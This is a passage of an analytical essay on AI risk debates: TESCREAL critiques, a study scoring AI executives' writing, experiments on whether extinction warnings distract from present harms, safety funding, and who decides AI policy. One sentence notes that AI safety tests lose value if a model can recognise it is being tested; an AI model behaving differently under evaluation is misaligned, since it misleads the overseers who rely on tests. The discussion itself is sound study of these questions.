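Torres's central claim in the encyclopedia entry *TESCREAL* is that the AGI race "emerged out of" the movement. This is largely right about the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, several of whom had close ties to singularitarians. According to Jaiswal's summary, billionaires sympathetic to these ideas, including Musk, Thiel and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, have contributed tens of billions of dollars.

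But the AI race may no longer depend on the ideology that helped start it. Investors put more than $100 billion into AI in 2024, and most of them probably wanted a profit. Governments want AI for their armies. These incentives would remain even if every AI executive stopped believing in the singularity. Persuading people to give up the ideology might therefore do little to slow the race now, although Torres presents the TESCREAL framework as a way to attack the race at its root.

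Gebru and Torres make a stronger case when they describe the harm. In an abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, they argue that engineers can properly test a system with a specific purpose but not an undefined one like AGI. A lift's engineers know how much weight it has to carry, but nobody can list everything people will ask a general-purpose AI to do. The race to build AGI also uses enormous amounts of energy, exploits workers and lets companies avoid blame by talking about AI as if it were a person.

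The argument about testing is strong, but it may be too broad. Medical schools can't test a doctor on every patient she will meet, but they can examine her on the mistakes most likely to kill someone. Developers can likewise test whether an AI will help someone make a bioweapon, even if they don't know all its other uses. Such tests give less assurance than testing a lift does, and much less if the AI can recognise a test.

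None of these harms depends on the history of eugenics. A company that underpays the people who label its data wrongs them just as much if its founder cares only about money. Many people whom Gebru and Torres call TESCREALists agree with them that nobody can show AGI to be safe, and some want to stop its development for that reason.

### What AI executives write

Gebru and Torres accuse companies of using talk of existential risk to present themselves as protectors of humanity while they build unsafe products. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) looked closely at the writing of what he calls the AI executive elite, which is one way to examine this accusation. He uses "Techno-Supremacy Doctrine" to mean an excessive trust in technology as the best answer to complicated social problems.

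He identified 19 people with great power over AI, including the heads of the largest AI companies, the managing partners of several investment firms, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. He chose 14 of 32 suitable texts published since 2017, two by each of the seven people who had written most on the subject. They were Altman, Amodei, Andreessen, the investors Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI.

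Pérez-Urbina then labelled individual sentences. A sentence that promised a technological utopia or treated technology as the main driver of progress counted two points in favour of the doctrine. Acknowledging a risk counted one point against it, and proposing a solution that wasn't mainly technological counted two against. He added up the points per 1,000 words and calculated two scores:

adherence = points for − points against

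balance = smaller total / (points for + points against)

A text with ten points for the doctrine and five against would have an adherence of 5 and a balance of 0.33. A balance of 0.5 means the two sides are equal, and 0 means the text is completely one-sided.

Ten of the 14 texts combined a promise of utopia with the claim that technology drives progress. Thirteen acknowledged some risk but then managed, justified or resolved it in a way that supported the doctrine. The other, Andreessen's manifesto, acknowledged none. Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one, and the highest and lowest scores both came after the release of ChatGPT.

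The executives also differed widely. Andreessen's texts were almost entirely one-sided, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy scored strongly against the doctrine. Pérez-Urbina found a style he calls "benign techno-optimism" in Amodei and Suleyman, who are hopeful about AI but want laws and institutions to steer it. He warns that this style could also help companies keep control of their own oversight.

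The scoring can make a cautious writer look like an enthusiast. Proposing a technical solution adds two points in favour of the doctrine, while warning of a danger subtracts one, so someone who twice warned of a danger and twice recommended alignment research in 1,000 words would score +2. If the danger is technical, recommending alignment research is hardly a sign of excessive faith in technology, even if a critic thinks the research naive.

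Comparing two texts per author also can't show whether the author's views changed or only the audience did. Pichai wrote about the need for regulation in the *Financial Times* in 2020 and about a "golden age of innovation" around an international summit in 2025. Pérez-Urbina acknowledges this problem, and says that his scores don't measure anyone's beliefs or the effect of the texts on society. His study is useful evidence of how powerful people justify what they do, but not of whether those justifications are sincere or effective.

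The executives' choices about what to sign may be more revealing. Eighteen of the 19 did not sign the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Two months later several of them, including Altman and Amodei, signed a one-sentence statement that required nothing of them. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

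This fits the accusation that companies use the language of safety when it requires little sacrifice. They may also have thought that a pause would fail or that competitors would ignore it. In any case, the accusation doesn't apply to everyone who talks about extinction, because some of them want to shut the companies down, not promote them.

### Whether extinction distracts people from present harms

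Even sincere warnings could do damage if they drew attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", advice that *Big bang, low bar* reports and criticizes. Members of the House of Lords have said that exaggerated fears about human survival must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

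In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how these narratives affect public opinion in three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with a total of 10,800 people. The first involved 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, each with a short introduction. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated AI's capacity to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

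The table shows how reading about existential threats changed people's ratings. Asterisks mark effects that remained statistically significant after correction for the large number of comparisons.

| What people rated | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | not measured | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | not measured | +0.12 |
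| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people, the figures in the last three rows should be mostly negative. Only one is, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. A real effect would matter because people who think that bias or disinformation has less impact may care less about preventing it. But the effect did not appear again in the third experiment, which was larger. People in every group of that experiment also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

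*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* takes the experiments to show that the distraction claim is untrue, and argues that worries about AI usually reinforce one another. The first experiment gives that idea some support, because reading about extinction also made people think AI more capable of immediate harm. But five headlines are not the same as years of news coverage. The ratings also didn't make people choose between worries, whereas an editor who puts extinction on the front page has to leave something else off. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes herself concluded more modestly that attention to long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

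In a later study of which messages make people act, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine. They argue that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, and report that their own tests of messages support this. If they are right, warnings of extinction are too weak to crowd out other messages, and pause campaigners have a practical reason to talk about present harms. Pause AI UK's surge in September 2026 is only a partial exception, because it followed news of actual hacking as well as warnings of extinction.

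### Money and laws

Public concern about AI can grow while people already harmed by it get less help. Suppose a parliament spends 100 hours a year on AI, all of it on present harms such as biased hiring software. Warnings of extinction then worry its members enough that they spend 160 hours, 80 of them on superintelligence. That leaves 80 hours for present harms, 20 fewer than before. If the total had risen to 200 hours, with the same 80 on superintelligence, present harms would have got 120. We can't tell from Hoes and Gilardi's experiments which of these happens, because they measured what people think, not what legislators or donors do.

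Donors have spent large sums on long-term risks. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, found that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna set up, had given $196 million to work on the potential risks of AI. Not all of that concerned existential risk. The foundation had given another $99 million to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness.

Whether this money would otherwise have helped the people AI already harms depends on what else the donors would have funded. Open Philanthropy also supports global health, so the alternative may well have been malaria nets. At GiveWell's estimate of $5,000 per life saved, $196 million could have saved about 39,000 people, if charities had been able to spend it all equally well. That is a serious loss for people alive today, but it is a different harm from neglecting algorithmic bias.

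A single law can address both present harms and possible catastrophes. The European Union's AI Act regulates software that screens job applicants, and it also requires the developers of the most capable models to assess the risk of large-scale harm. Rules on outside testing and reporting accidents could help with both kinds of danger. But a regulator with twenty inspectors has to divide their time between, for example, a bank's lending software and a laboratory's newest model. Researchers could study how concern about extinction affects these decisions by comparing budgets, staff time and enforcement before and after governments became interested in it, but nobody seems to have done so.

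### Small groups deciding for everyone

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp study existential risk and object to their field's dominant approach. In a revised version of their paper (2024), they describe this approach as a combination of transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, the view that people should create the greatest possible sum of well-being. They argue that few people hold all three views.

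They have some evidence for this. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men. The evidence is indirect and partly old, but the conclusion is plausible.

An unusual ethical view can affect what counts as a disaster. Bostrom originally defined existential catastrophe to include any permanent failure to reach technological maturity. A society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology would therefore belong in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone. Most people would presumably see a large difference between the two.

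Cremer and Kemp concede that an unrepresentative view can still be right and that scholars may explore unpopular ideas. But they worry that a small group, with billionaires among its funders and advisers, influences governments and the United Nations, and might recommend measures that do more harm than the dangers they are meant to prevent. They would separate the study of how a catastrophe could happen from the question of how bad it would be, and give the public more say over what to do.

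Seismologists are not a representative group either, but few people object, because seismologists estimate the danger of an earthquake and voters decide how much to spend on stronger buildings. This is a sensible division of labour. People would have more reason to object if seismologists could rebuild the city without asking anyone.

AI companies can train a more powerful model without the agreement of the people it may endanger, whereas campaigners can get a halt only by persuading governments, which in a democracy answer to voters. Häggström's demand for majority consent is therefore a stronger objection to those who hasten AI than to those who campaign to halt it.

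Accelerationists can reply that nobody voted on the steam engine, and that people show what they want by what they buy. This is a good defence of products whose risks fall mainly on their customers, but it doesn't work for a superintelligence, because if it killed everyone, the dead would include people who had never used a chatbot.

The objection also applies in part to those who would halt AI. If the United States and China agreed to stop, the same woman would have to live with the delay even if her government had no part in the decision. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither the debate about utopia and doom nor the usual list of immediate harms adequately describes AI's dangers to poorer countries. Campaigners who appeal to democracy must also accept that they could lose. The Americans in Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment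 thought present harms more likely than existential ones, and voters who share that view might regulate deepfakes but let work on superintelligence continue.

Critics of both camps can be just as unrepresentative. Brennan points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one, and has called for slowing or completely halting technological innovation. Halting innovation would affect far more people than pausing AI. Premature babies, for instance, survive because of machines that earlier generations invented. Torres may not have meant the call literally, but few people would vote for it as written.

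A citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen members hear evidence and make recommendations, is one way to give ordinary people a larger part. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens discussed abortion in 2016 and 2017 and recommended changing the law, and two-thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. An American assembly on superintelligence could find out what well-informed Americans want, but it would leave out about 96% of the people the decision would affect.
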